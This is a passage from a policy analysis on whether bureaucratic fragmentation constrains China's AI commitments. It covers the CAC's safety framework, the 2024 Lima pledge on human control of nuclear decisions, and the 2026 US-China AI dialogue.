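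The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a national risk framework released in September 2025, is the main sign that the CAC's work is widening. The CAC and the bodies under it have also begun to address psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. But the framework is voluntary, so companies do not have to test for the dangers it describes or withhold a model that fails the tests.

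Guidance can become binding in practice through technical standards. The 2025 standard for generative AI is formally only recommended, but it supports the CAC's filing process, so a developer that ignores it may not be cleared. Its drafters included CNCERT, DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so agencies and companies with different interests can at least write detailed tests together. CSET questions whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

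TC260 began this process quickly for content, publishing a technical document for the filings in February 2024, six months after the generative AI measures took effect. In the document, which appears in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, TC260 also told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks. TC260 has started the same process for the framework's wider list of dangers, but ten months after the framework appeared, China still lacked the frontier evaluator that Asia Society had looked for.

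Progress on extreme risks has been slower, as we would expect if fragmentation were a real constraint, but other explanations are also plausible. A binding regulation backed the content tests from the start, but none backed the framework. Testing for loss of control is also scientifically harder than testing for banned phrases. The United States has not made frontier testing mandatory either. Chinese leaders may also not want to slow their companies.

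The domestic record therefore supports a narrower version of the view that fragmentation constrains Beijing. Despite fragmentation, Beijing can impose binding rules on its companies when one agency can run the system, and sometimes even when several must act. Fragmentation may still delay a commitment on extreme risks, because several bodies would have to contribute expertise and accept the results.

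A rule that let the CAC block a model because of its biological or hacking abilities alone would be strong evidence that the agencies could overcome this problem. The CAC might already be able to do this informally, by refusing to accept a filing until the developer removes the ability. Foreign governments would probably not find out, because the CAC announces only the models that pass.

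## Human control over nuclear weapons and other military uses

The CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, but neither it nor the ministries that meet the Americans have any say over how the Chinese military uses AI. If fragmentation holds Chinese negotiators back anywhere, it should be on military subjects, where only Xi has authority over both the diplomats and the officers. Yet the two governments' clearest promise on AI is a military one. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still called this the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries.

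Chinese officials resisted the idea for about a year before Xi accepted it. That change helps show whether the obstacle was the agencies or what the leadership wanted.

### A year of American requests

The United States had already promised on its own to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions and wanted China to do the same. Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, some American experts expected this to be easy. One expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) said "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

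The summit produced neither an agreement nor formal talks on the subject. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing it with Wang Yi. Lawfare called the American goal too ambitious, partly because the two countries had seldom talked directly about military AI. Washington also had little to offer in return, since it had already made the promise it wanted from Beijing.

American and Chinese officials held a rare meeting on arms control the same month. The Americans proposed advance notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline and measures to avoid dangerous incidents in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that by May 2024 China had declined a second meeting and given no substantive response. That month Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American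 statement on human control.

The Americans apparently raised the subject at the Geneva talks two weeks later. In June, The Washington Times (2024) reported that at the talks Beijing had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces. It cited Tarun Chhabra, who had led the White House side, but described the rejection in its own words. In the remarks it quoted, Chhabra only described American policy and said that all countries should adopt it. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* later repeated that China had refused, but it relied on the same remarks, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

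The Chinese delegation's answer therefore remains unclear. A rejection of the principle would point to open disagreement. If the delegation replied that nuclear weapons were a matter for the PLA, which had no representative in the room, that would support both the constraint and tactical readings. A diplomat who changed the subject would have left the Americans with much the same impression.

Beijing's reluctance may have been more about nuclear weapons than about AI. At the conference where Chhabra spoke, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said that China avoided any discussion that might suggest it was prepared to limit its nuclear buildup. The Pentagon expected China to increase from 500 operational warheads to 1,000 by 2030. Campbell thought Beijing might still be willing to talk about AI in military command, because both countries understood some of the dangers.

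In those months, it was an American official who gave a bureaucratic answer to a nuclear proposal. In May 2024, a senator asked Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's top arms control official, about China's proposal to discuss a pledge by each country not to use nuclear weapons first. She said the matter would have to go through the interagency process, in which American departments agree on a common position. She may have been describing a real procedure, politely avoiding an unwelcome proposal, or both. An observer in Beijing would have had as much trouble telling which as Americans have with Chinese officials.

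### The suspension of arms control talks

Beijing had been vague about arms control until July 2024, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China had suspended discussions of a new round of talks because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. Lin blamed Washington and said it would have to respect China's core interests before the talks could resume.

This is fairly strong evidence against the view that Beijing habitually uses its bureaucracy as an excuse. The MFA does not control China's nuclear weapons and cannot speak for the PLA, so it had a plausible excuse, but it gave a political reason instead. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, Reuters, 2026) notes that China has also long openly given another reason for avoiding formal nuclear talks, which is that its arsenal is far smaller than those of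 the United States and Russia.

Taiwan may still have been a pretext, since China had already declined a follow-up meeting by May, two months before Lin's announcement. But if China was using Taiwan as a pretext for avoiding the talks, it did not also need to use bureaucratic fragmentation as one.

The Chinese system could evidently produce launch notices when its leaders wanted them. In September 2024, two months after suspending the talks, China gave the United States some advance notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, as the Pentagon confirmed. A single notice is easier to arrange than a standing duty to give them, but China has had such a duty under an agreement with Russia since 2009. These precedents make the constraint reading of the eight months of silence before the announcement less convincing. On that reading, launch notices would have required the consent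 of the PLA's Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and perhaps the diplomats could not obtain it.

### China's record on multilateral texts

Chinese diplomats have been willing to write about military AI in general terms. In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In it, China urged countries, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly and not to seek absolute military advantage through it. China also called for humans to keep control of weapons and be able to halt them at any time.

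This paper makes it hard to argue that the PLA's separate chain of command prevents the MFA from addressing military AI at all. But it was not binding, and Beijing could define the terms it used. Under China's narrow definition of an autonomous weapon, nearly any real weapon would count as under human control.

At the REAIM summits, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, governments chose whether to endorse texts that others had drafted. China has endorsed one of the three texts.

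| Summit and text | China | United States | Chinese explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023: call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed | Its envoy warned against seeking military dominance through AI and preferred to work through the UN |
| Seoul, September 2024: blueprint for action | Did not endorse | Endorsed | The MFA referred to China's own principles for governing AI and named no specific objection |
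| A Coruña, February 2026: declaration | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | The analyst Jin cited China's need for room to develop military AI and the difficulty of verifying rules |

The call to action in The Hague was general and contained no nuclear pledge. GZERO Media reports that 60 of the roughly 100 countries present in Seoul adopted a more specific text. They promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions" critical to decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. This promise could cover systems that warn of an attack or help plan a response, as well as the final order to fire.

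The MFA and the PLA were as separate in 2023 as in 2024, so that separation alone cannot explain why China accepted the 2023 text and refused the 2024 one. Real fragmentation could still explain the refusal, because a more specific text gives more bodies a reason to object. A policy choice could also explain it, since the more specific text would have limited China's options more. Beijing may also have disliked endorsing a nuclear pledge that the United States and its allies had already made and were promoting to others.

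China did not name an objection in Seoul, which fits the tactical reading slightly better than its announcement about Taiwan does. But vague answers at press conferences are ordinary diplomacy, and Chinese officials do not appear to have blamed internal procedures. The United States also declined the declaration in 2026, so Chinese bureaucracy is hardly needed to explain why a major military power would refuse.

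### The Lima statement

Two months after the Seoul summit, China accepted a nuclear pledge when Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ..." and stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner".

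China confirmed the sentence on nuclear weapons in almost the same words. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) includes it near the end but leaves out the sentence on other military AI. A few hours later, the ministry published *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which contains both. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between lines Xi Biden's last meeting* suggests that the low placement in the first text may reflect China's reluctance, since earlier reports had described the Americans as pushing for the agreement.

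Beijing conceded little by accepting the wording on military AI, because it had already called for prudent and responsible development in a position paper three years earlier. The nuclear sentence was a real change, but a narrower one than the Seoul text would have required. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform that decision.

At a press briefing after the meeting, a reporter asked Sullivan how China's position had changed since its refusal in Seoul. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today" (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The reporter had assumed that officials negotiated the sentence in advance, and Sullivan did not dispute that.

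Those officials probably included Wang Yi, because Biden's aides had left the subject to him and Sullivan a year earlier. China's readout lists only Wang and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, as attending the meeting with Xi. Neither is a military officer, but Xi could speak for the PLA himself.

The division of authority in Beijing did not change noticeably between September and November, so something else must have changed. The narrower wording may have made the pledge acceptable. Xi may have preferred exchanging a promise with an American president to joining a list of 60 countries, or he may have wanted to steady relations before Donald Trump returned to office. Washington had also just put its own policy in writing. *China says no to AI powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that a national security memorandum in October explicitly barred using AI to get around existing safeguards on launching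 nuclear weapons. Under all of these explanations, the earlier obstacle was mainly what the leadership wanted.

If The Washington Times accurately described the rejection in Geneva, a change of mind by China's leaders is a better explanation than slow bureaucratic clearance. The leaders may have been willing from the start, and officials may have needed twelve months to clear one sentence with the PLA and the security bodies. Nothing published rules this out. But an official waiting for clearance would normally have deferred the question rather than rejected it, and Beijing could presumably have cleared the sentence much faster if Xi had asked.

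### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had reached an agreement on military AI, which he called one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. He used the term "SI", short for "super intelligence", which the Trump administration prefers to "AI".

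Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

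If humans must take part in every military decision, a drone could not choose a target by itself. But if they must take part only in launching a major operation, a commander could order an attack and let software make thousands of later targeting choices. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

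China's account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. Xi had already used the phrase at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

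| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima 2024, nuclear weapons | Humans should control the decision to use them | The same |
| Lima 2024, other military AI | Weigh the risks and develop it prudently and responsibly | Left out of the readout, included in the second text |
| Shenzhen 2026, military decisions | Humans always involved, with no autonomous AI in major military actions | No mention of military decisions, only that AI in general should stay under human control |

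Beijing does not appear to have confirmed the agreement in Bessent's terms, although after Lima it published the agreed sentences within hours. Most likely, Xi repeated his general phrase, Trump agreed, and Bessent applied it to the military. Xi may instead have accepted something more specific in the meeting and preferred not to publish it.

Bessent had a reason to make the result sound firm, since the trip produced few tangible victories, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt. An earlier claim also suggests some caution about American accounts. After the September summit, the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But in November Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's words and used "super intelligence" only for Trump's.

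The two leaders could have put a promise in writing that same day, when they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. The summary of the declaration in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists nuclear war, UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts, but not AI. This is weak evidence of Chinese reluctance, because Russia also had to approve the text and reportedly still has a Cold War system that can launch nuclear missiles automatically if its leaders are killed.

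Fragmentation does not easily explain the missing confirmation. Xi had already taken up the subject, and China's 2021 position paper had called for human control of weapons in general. Repeating that position would have required little or no consultation. Beijing may have left out the confirmation because a promise to Washington carries more weight than a statement of principle addressed to everyone.

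### How much a one-sentence promise can show

The Lima statement offers one test of whether the fragmentation is real or tactical. The obstacle disappeared once Xi decided, which suggests that a lack of will had mattered more than a lack of authority. The agencies' actions after such a decision are more informative, but this one gave them little to carry out.

No ministry had to write a regulation, and the PLA probably did not have to change any equipment or procedure. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that either country would give AI control of its nuclear weapons, and he presented the sentence as a basic principle to build on. The agencies accepted a promise that required nothing of them, so their acceptance is little evidence of whether they would accept a more demanding one.

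The harder questions concern the use of AI before the decision to fire. Suppose an AI system analyzes satellite and radar data and estimates a 95 percent chance that missiles are on their way. A second system recommends a response, and a commander has six minutes to approve it. This arrangement complies with the Lima statement because a human makes the decision. But the commander may be unable to check the warning in that time, and the software has largely determined the choice.

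A promise that covered this example would have to specify which systems it applied to, how reliable they must be and what a commander must be able to check. Each country would also want evidence that the other was complying. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a program interprets a radar signal. Few militaries would let inspectors examine their software, and any that did could replace it after the inspectors left.

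Washington's goals in 2024 included a "risk hierarchy" for military AI, which would rank uses by danger, and an exchange of information on how each country tests military systems, according to The Washington Times. Either would require officers and weapons engineers to take part alongside diplomats. An exchange on testing would therefore reveal much more than the Lima statement did about whether bureaucratic fragmentation really constrains China.

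China also has substantive reasons to avoid such an exchange. AI could help an enemy find mobile missiles and submarines by sorting through large amounts of sensor data, and Chinese military writings have warned that this could weaken China's nuclear forces. A country with a smaller arsenal depends more on hiding it, so Beijing might refuse to describe its warning and command systems even if all Chinese agencies agreed with one another.

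Little seems to have followed from the Lima statement in two years, but both governments are responsible for that. The Biden administration had two months left in office when the statement was made, and Sullivan said he had received no assurances that Trump would carry the agreement forward. The Trump administration then let the official AI dialogue lapse until September 2026. The lack of progress is therefore poor evidence that China's agencies failed to carry out the agreement, since nobody had given them any work to do on it.

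### Why the PLA has stayed away

The Lowy Institute reports that Sullivan expected much of the work after Lima to go through military channels. Neither government appears to have announced that any PLA body has taken part in that work or in the official AI talks. Officers could have discussed AI privately in other meetings, and outsiders might not know. Before Gregory Allen's 2022 paper, for example, few people knew that the PLA had twice refused to put AI on the agenda of defense talks.

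One explanation is the PLA's separate chain of command. Neither the MFA nor MOFCOM can order an officer to attend, so a diplomat who wanted a PLA expert in the delegation would have to ask, and the PLA could refuse without giving a reason.

Officers also have little to gain from volunteering. They would risk revealing secrets in a meeting run by civilians, and purges have made mistakes more dangerous. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences dropped Liu Guozhi, who had led the PLA's science and technology commission until 2021, from its membership list. Asia Society connects his removal with the purges but finds that the commission's local teams have kept working. The purges may therefore have made officers more cautious about foreigners without stopping the PLA's own work on AI.

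The other explanation is that the leadership chooses to keep the PLA out. Xi commands the armed forces and could send an officer to the talks. He has made similar decisions before. Beijing cut off several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. At the Woodside summit in November 2023, Xi agreed to restore military contacts.

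By the time of the Lima meeting, the two militaries had resumed defense policy talks, meetings on safety at sea and contacts between regional commanders. The two defense ministers had also met in Singapore in May 2024, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. The Chinese military's separate chain of command did not prevent these contacts. Its officers meet Americans, even to discuss sensitive subjects, when the leadership approves.

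The second explanation is stronger. The PLA's separate chain of command explains why a diplomat cannot bring officers into the talks, but it doesn't explain why Xi hasn't. His limited attention may be part of the reason. Still, he had several chances to add a military group during his three summits with Trump in 2026, and he has evidently been content without one.

That does not show that China is using fragmentation as a tactic, because no Chinese official is on record saying that China would accept limits on military AI if the PLA could join the talks. China could be keeping officers away out of secrecy, a wish to catch up with the United States or distrust of American intentions, none of which depends on how Beijing divides authority.

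Washington's own choices also make the PLA's absence less telling. The American list in Geneva did not include the Pentagon, and the Treasury, which leads the current talks, has no authority over American weapons. It would be more revealing if Washington invited China to a meeting of military experts, with Pentagon officials present, on a narrow subject such as testing for false alarms. If Xi accepted and the PLA then sent nobody who could discuss the subject, that would be the best military evidence so far for the constraint reading. If Beijing replied that the MFA could not speak for the PLA, while the two militaries kept meeting about safety at sea, that would support the tactical reading.

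## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

The two governments resumed official talks on AI in September 2026, after a gap of more than two years. This time Beijing seems to have wanted them. Chinese officials repeatedly told American officials that the talks were important and saw them as a major result of the coming Trump–Xi summit, according to Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

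The more a government wants a result from a negotiation, the more reason it has to put someone in charge rather than leave its ministries uncoordinated. For the first round, Beijing chose Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads its trade negotiations with Washington. It has been less clear about who is responsible for the dialogue when he and Bessent are not meeting.

### Who spoke for China, from May to September

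Trump and Xi agreed to hold the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced the agreement on May 19, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The idea already had supporters among Chinese experts. According to AI Safety China, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue in January, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February.

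Bessent said in May that meetings could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. The most direct sign of Chinese indecision is a Reuters report of July 22, carried by AsiaOne, in which one source said the Chinese authorities would deliberate for another month before deciding which officials from which ministries would take part. If fragmentation is a real constraint, it would be expected to cause this kind of delay on a subject that no agency is clearly in charge of.

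However, the same report describes the American side as unprepared. Washington had chosen Bessent to lead its side but had not settled on the other participants, and the two governments had not agreed on an agenda or location. The source also said that China wanted technical rather than political discussions, and finding the right technical people takes longer than sending diplomats.

By September 4, Beijing had apparently still not chosen who would lead its side of the talks. One of Chen's sources thought it could be He, Bessent's counterpart under diplomatic protocol. But Beijing might also consider Ding Xuexiang, who ranks higher and coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Ding's portfolio includes the NDRC, so choosing him would have brought the talks closer to the agency that reportedly coordinates AI policy. The American plans were no firmer. Chen's sources expected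 the talks in mid-September, while a Treasury spokesperson said the two sides "may meet in October".

On September 20, He met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade, despite its headline, and ends with a single sentence on AI. According to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026), Bessent told reporters that the talks had focused on trade and AI and that the two sides would meet again, but gave no further details. Four days later, MOFCOM called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism and promised to stay in touch with Washington about follow-up work under it, Global Times reported.

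| Date | Step | Who spoke for China | Who spoke for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agreement to hold talks | MFA spokesperson | Bessent |
| September 20 | First round, in New York | He Lifeng, and later MOFCOM | Bessent and Greer |
| September 26 | Dialogue and incident channel announced | Wang Yi and the MFA | White House |
| October 8 | Question about the next meeting | MFA spokesperson, who referred it elsewhere | Nobody |
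| November 10 | Expected agenda | Nobody | Bessent |
| November 19–20 | Shenzhen summit | Xi, as reported by Xinhua | Trump and Bessent |

After Reuters reported its indecision, Beijing took about two months to choose a leader for the talks and hold them, in time for the summit on September 24. The Geneva talks had taken six months to arrange after the Woodside summit. Beijing's slow choice of ministries therefore did not prevent the meeting, though it may have affected what kind of meeting it was. Beijing reportedly hoped for technical talks but got a session attached to a tariff negotiation, and neither government appears to have named any technical experts who attended. Outsiders do not know whether the Chinese agencies failed to agree on whom to send or the Americans had nobody for them to talk to.

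### What the two governments announced

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House published its version of the results in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

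The fullest Chinese account comes from Wang Yi, who briefed reporters traveling with Xi. In Xinhua's *开辟大国相处正确之道 书写中美关系历史新篇* (2026), Wang said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the "China-US AI dialogue mechanism", discuss risks and benefits, and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The MFA said the next exchange would be in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

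| Subject | White House | Wang Yi and the MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | Announced, but missing from Wang's remarks on AI |

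The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general, but most experts reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. Until someone defines the term, one government could decide that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident" and did not require a warning.

Wang's failure to mention the incident channel is weak evidence of Chinese reluctance. CBS News reports that both governments announced the channel, and a minister summarizing a three-day visit will leave things out. Perhaps more interesting, Wang discussed AI after the Middle East, in the part of the briefing about great powers' global responsibilities, and left it out of his list of results from the trade talks. Two days earlier, MOFCOM had presented the AI talks as part of the trade mechanism.

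Each ministry described the dialogue in terms of its own work. They may have been addressing different audiences, or may not yet have settled which of them was in charge.

### November and the Shenzhen summit

Neither government appears to have announced that the exchange planned for November took place. On November 17, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not given a date for it. A week earlier, Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments may therefore have counted the summit as the exchange, or they may have held a session in private or let the date slip.

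Bessent and Greer also spoke with He by video in early November. The headline in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai mentions only China's objections to new American trade restrictions, though AI could have come up.

The summit seems to have added little on frontier models. Before it, Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Afterwards he described an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but AsiaOne's account of his remarks mentions neither testing nor a separate AI session. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but does not specify them. Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one confirms this agreement. According to the same BigGo report, Trump said the leaders discussed superintelligence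 but did not go into a definition.

If the November exchange did not happen, the lapse would be weak evidence about Chinese bureaucracy, because the exchange also depended on the Americans. It would be stronger evidence if Washington had proposed a date and Beijing had not replied, but nobody has reported this.

Beijing's silence about its aims is somewhat more informative. According to an analysis from CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University, China has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of the discussion. But analysts told Reuters in July that Beijing wanted to discuss Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models.

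Fragmentation could explain why nobody published these priorities, since several agencies would have to approve a full agenda. But negotiators often wait for the other side to propose first, even when they want an agreement. Beijing may also have seen little point in publishing demands about American regulation that Washington was likely to reject.

### The question the foreign ministry passed on

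On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked MFA spokesperson Mao Ning when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the "competent authorities", meaning whichever Chinese department was in charge, but did not name one (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*, 2026).

This is the closest any Chinese official has come in the public record to citing the division of authority when asked about the AI talks. The MFA may have answered this way because it did not manage the dialogue, or because it did and did not want to discuss it. Its other answers that autumn help distinguish between these explanations.

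The ministry was willing to discuss the dialogue in general. On September 28 a foreign reporter asked whether China was adopting the American approach to governing AI by accepting a mechanism focused on safety and alerts. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) prints the whole question. It was more awkward than the one about dates, but Guo answered it without referring it to anyone. He said China still wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to talk to Washington.

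The MFA also has a different way of avoiding questions about meetings it helps to arrange. Xinhua's *外交部：中美双方就两国元首互动保持着密切沟通* (2026) reports that on November 12 Mao said only that the two sides were in close communication about contacts between the leaders. Four days later, a reporter asked whether an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains would affect the summit. Mao objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI and again said the two sides were in communication, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Neither answer gave details, but Mao did not send the reporters to another department.

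Mao could have avoided the question in October with the usual phrase about communication, so the referral suggests that the MFA did not control the schedule. MOFCOM was probably the department Mao meant, or one of them, because it had described the first round as part of its own mechanism two weeks earlier.

This evidence comes from a handful of press answers. An analyst might reasonably think the referral twice as likely if the MFA did not manage the dialogue as if it did. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of about 67 percent that the MFA did not manage it. However, both governments had already said that the next exchange would take place in November, which counts against this explanation because Mao could have repeated that without consulting anyone. Mao may have avoided doing so because the date was already in doubt.

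Even if the MFA did not manage the dialogue, that would not show that China was unable to make commitments. Governments routinely assign a subject to one department and have the others refer questions to it. A State Department spokesperson asked about the same meeting might well have referred the reporter to the Treasury.

There would be more evidence that the fragmentation is real if MOFCOM had also referred the reporter to another agency, and that agency had done the same. Beijing avoids no obligation by deflecting a journalist. The fragmentation would look tactical if a Chinese negotiator referred the Americans to another agency when they asked for a commitment, but there is no report of that.

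### What the trade channel adds and leaves out

With He Lifeng, the talks have a much more senior leader than they did in Geneva, where both governments sent mid-level officials. He Lifeng is a vice premier and runs the office of a party commission that Xi chairs, so he has a better chance of getting decisions from the top leadership than the head of an MFA department. He also speaks to Bessent regularly. Besides the New York talks, they held video calls in July and November, whereas the Geneva delegations met only once.

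The trade channel also makes it easier to exchange an AI commitment for something else, such as the relief from chip controls that Washington refused to consider in 2024. Bessent and He Lifeng both deal with tariffs and could in principle negotiate such a bargain, but there is little sign of one on chips. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy and that China had placed few orders because it was trying to develop its own.

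Linking AI to trade also means that a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop the AI talks even if both sides wanted to continue them. On November 16, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers. The leaders met anyway, and Beijing does not appear to have suspended the dialogue. In 2024, by contrast, it suspended arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

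The larger weakness may be that relevant Chinese agencies were absent from the New York talks. Xinhua and Reuters name only He, Bessent and Greer in their accounts. Neither mentions the CAC, MIIT or the PLA, although some agencies may have sent unnamed officials. In Geneva, both governments had listed six Chinese bodies. The CAC would have been an obvious participant because it tests Chinese models and, according to Chen, had publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks" in late August or early September. The Chinese delegation in Geneva had reportedly dismissed such risks as academic.

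The order of events makes it less likely that Beijing chose the trade channel as a tactic to keep its model regulators away from American questions. By July, four of Reuters' sources already knew that Bessent would lead the American side, while Beijing was still deciding whom to send. Protocol then favored He. If Washington had chosen a technology official, Beijing would probably have had to choose someone else.

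Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Chinese science minister Yin Hejun were another possible pairing for the dialogue. They met around the start of September at a G20 summit on innovation, and Kratsios called the meeting "great". Bessent said his own exchanges on AI with Chinese officials at a G20 finance meeting that week had been "limited".

At the innovation summit, China also signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement meant to discourage governments from adopting AI-specific regulations. This was odd, because China already has such regulations and is planning a general AI law. Beijing may have decided that signing would do no harm, or the officials who agreed to the text may not have consulted the regulators. In the second case, fragmentation led Chinese officials to accept a principle that other parts of their government were likely to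 ignore, which is a different problem from the one analysts usually describe.

The trade channel does not reach the PLA, but the US Treasury does not control American weapons either. Both governments also announced at the September summit that they would speed up work on military crisis communications, and Wang said the two militaries should keep up regular dialogue. They therefore kept military contacts separate from the AI talks, except in the leaders' own statements on military decisions. Washington accepted this separation too, though it may be unwise.

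Beijing may have found the trade channel convenient because the CAC, the NDRC and the MFA could each claim to lead on AI, and putting He in charge avoided choosing among them. This would fit the combined reading, since the leadership would have worked around the fragmentation without ending it. The arrangement is enough for talks between senior officials, but it would be harder to sustain if the two sides began comparing model tests, because He would then need the CAC or the testing laboratories to take part.

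### Who speaks for Washington on frontier models

Washington had not settled which agency was responsible for frontier models either. The Treasury led the talks, but the Commerce Department tested models and ran the chip controls. Bessent had said publicly that the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick differed on AI chips. After the Shenzhen summit he played down the differences, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

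Days after the White House announced the dialogue, Kratsios warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Bessent expected it to cover pre-release testing and human control of AI. These positions are compatible as long as the United States and China only compare methods, but they would conflict if Beijing agreed to a common standard and asked the United States to follow it.

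Trump could settle such disputes, much as Xi can in Beijing, but he also resisted new limits. In September he accepted the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In June he had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for checking frontier models for cybersecurity risks before release. By early September the government had not published the criteria for those checks, so an American negotiator could not easily have explained to the Chinese what they required.

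Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models sufficiently. Around the start of September, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits should apply equally to both countries' models.

According to one of Chen's sources, Washington also relied on an outsider, former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, to sound out Chinese counterparts about its proposals for the dialogue. This suggests that Washington, too, lacked an office with the standing and contacts to do this work, though it does not prove disorder, since governments often use unofficial go-betweens.

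Chinese fragmentation still harms the talks even if the US government is fragmented too. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has an independent 60 percent chance of getting its own agencies behind a common definition of an AI incident. The chance that both succeed is 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6). If Beijing were certain to succeed, that figure would rise only to 60 percent. Anyone who blames the poor results on Chinese fragmentation alone is assuming that Washington's chance of success is close to 100 percent.

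American officials disagree on television and social media, so their divisions look like ordinary politics. Chinese officials seldom argue in public, so foreigners have to infer their divisions from an agency's absence or a spokesperson's choice of phrase. As a result, foreigners can easily assume that the Chinese divisions need a special explanation.

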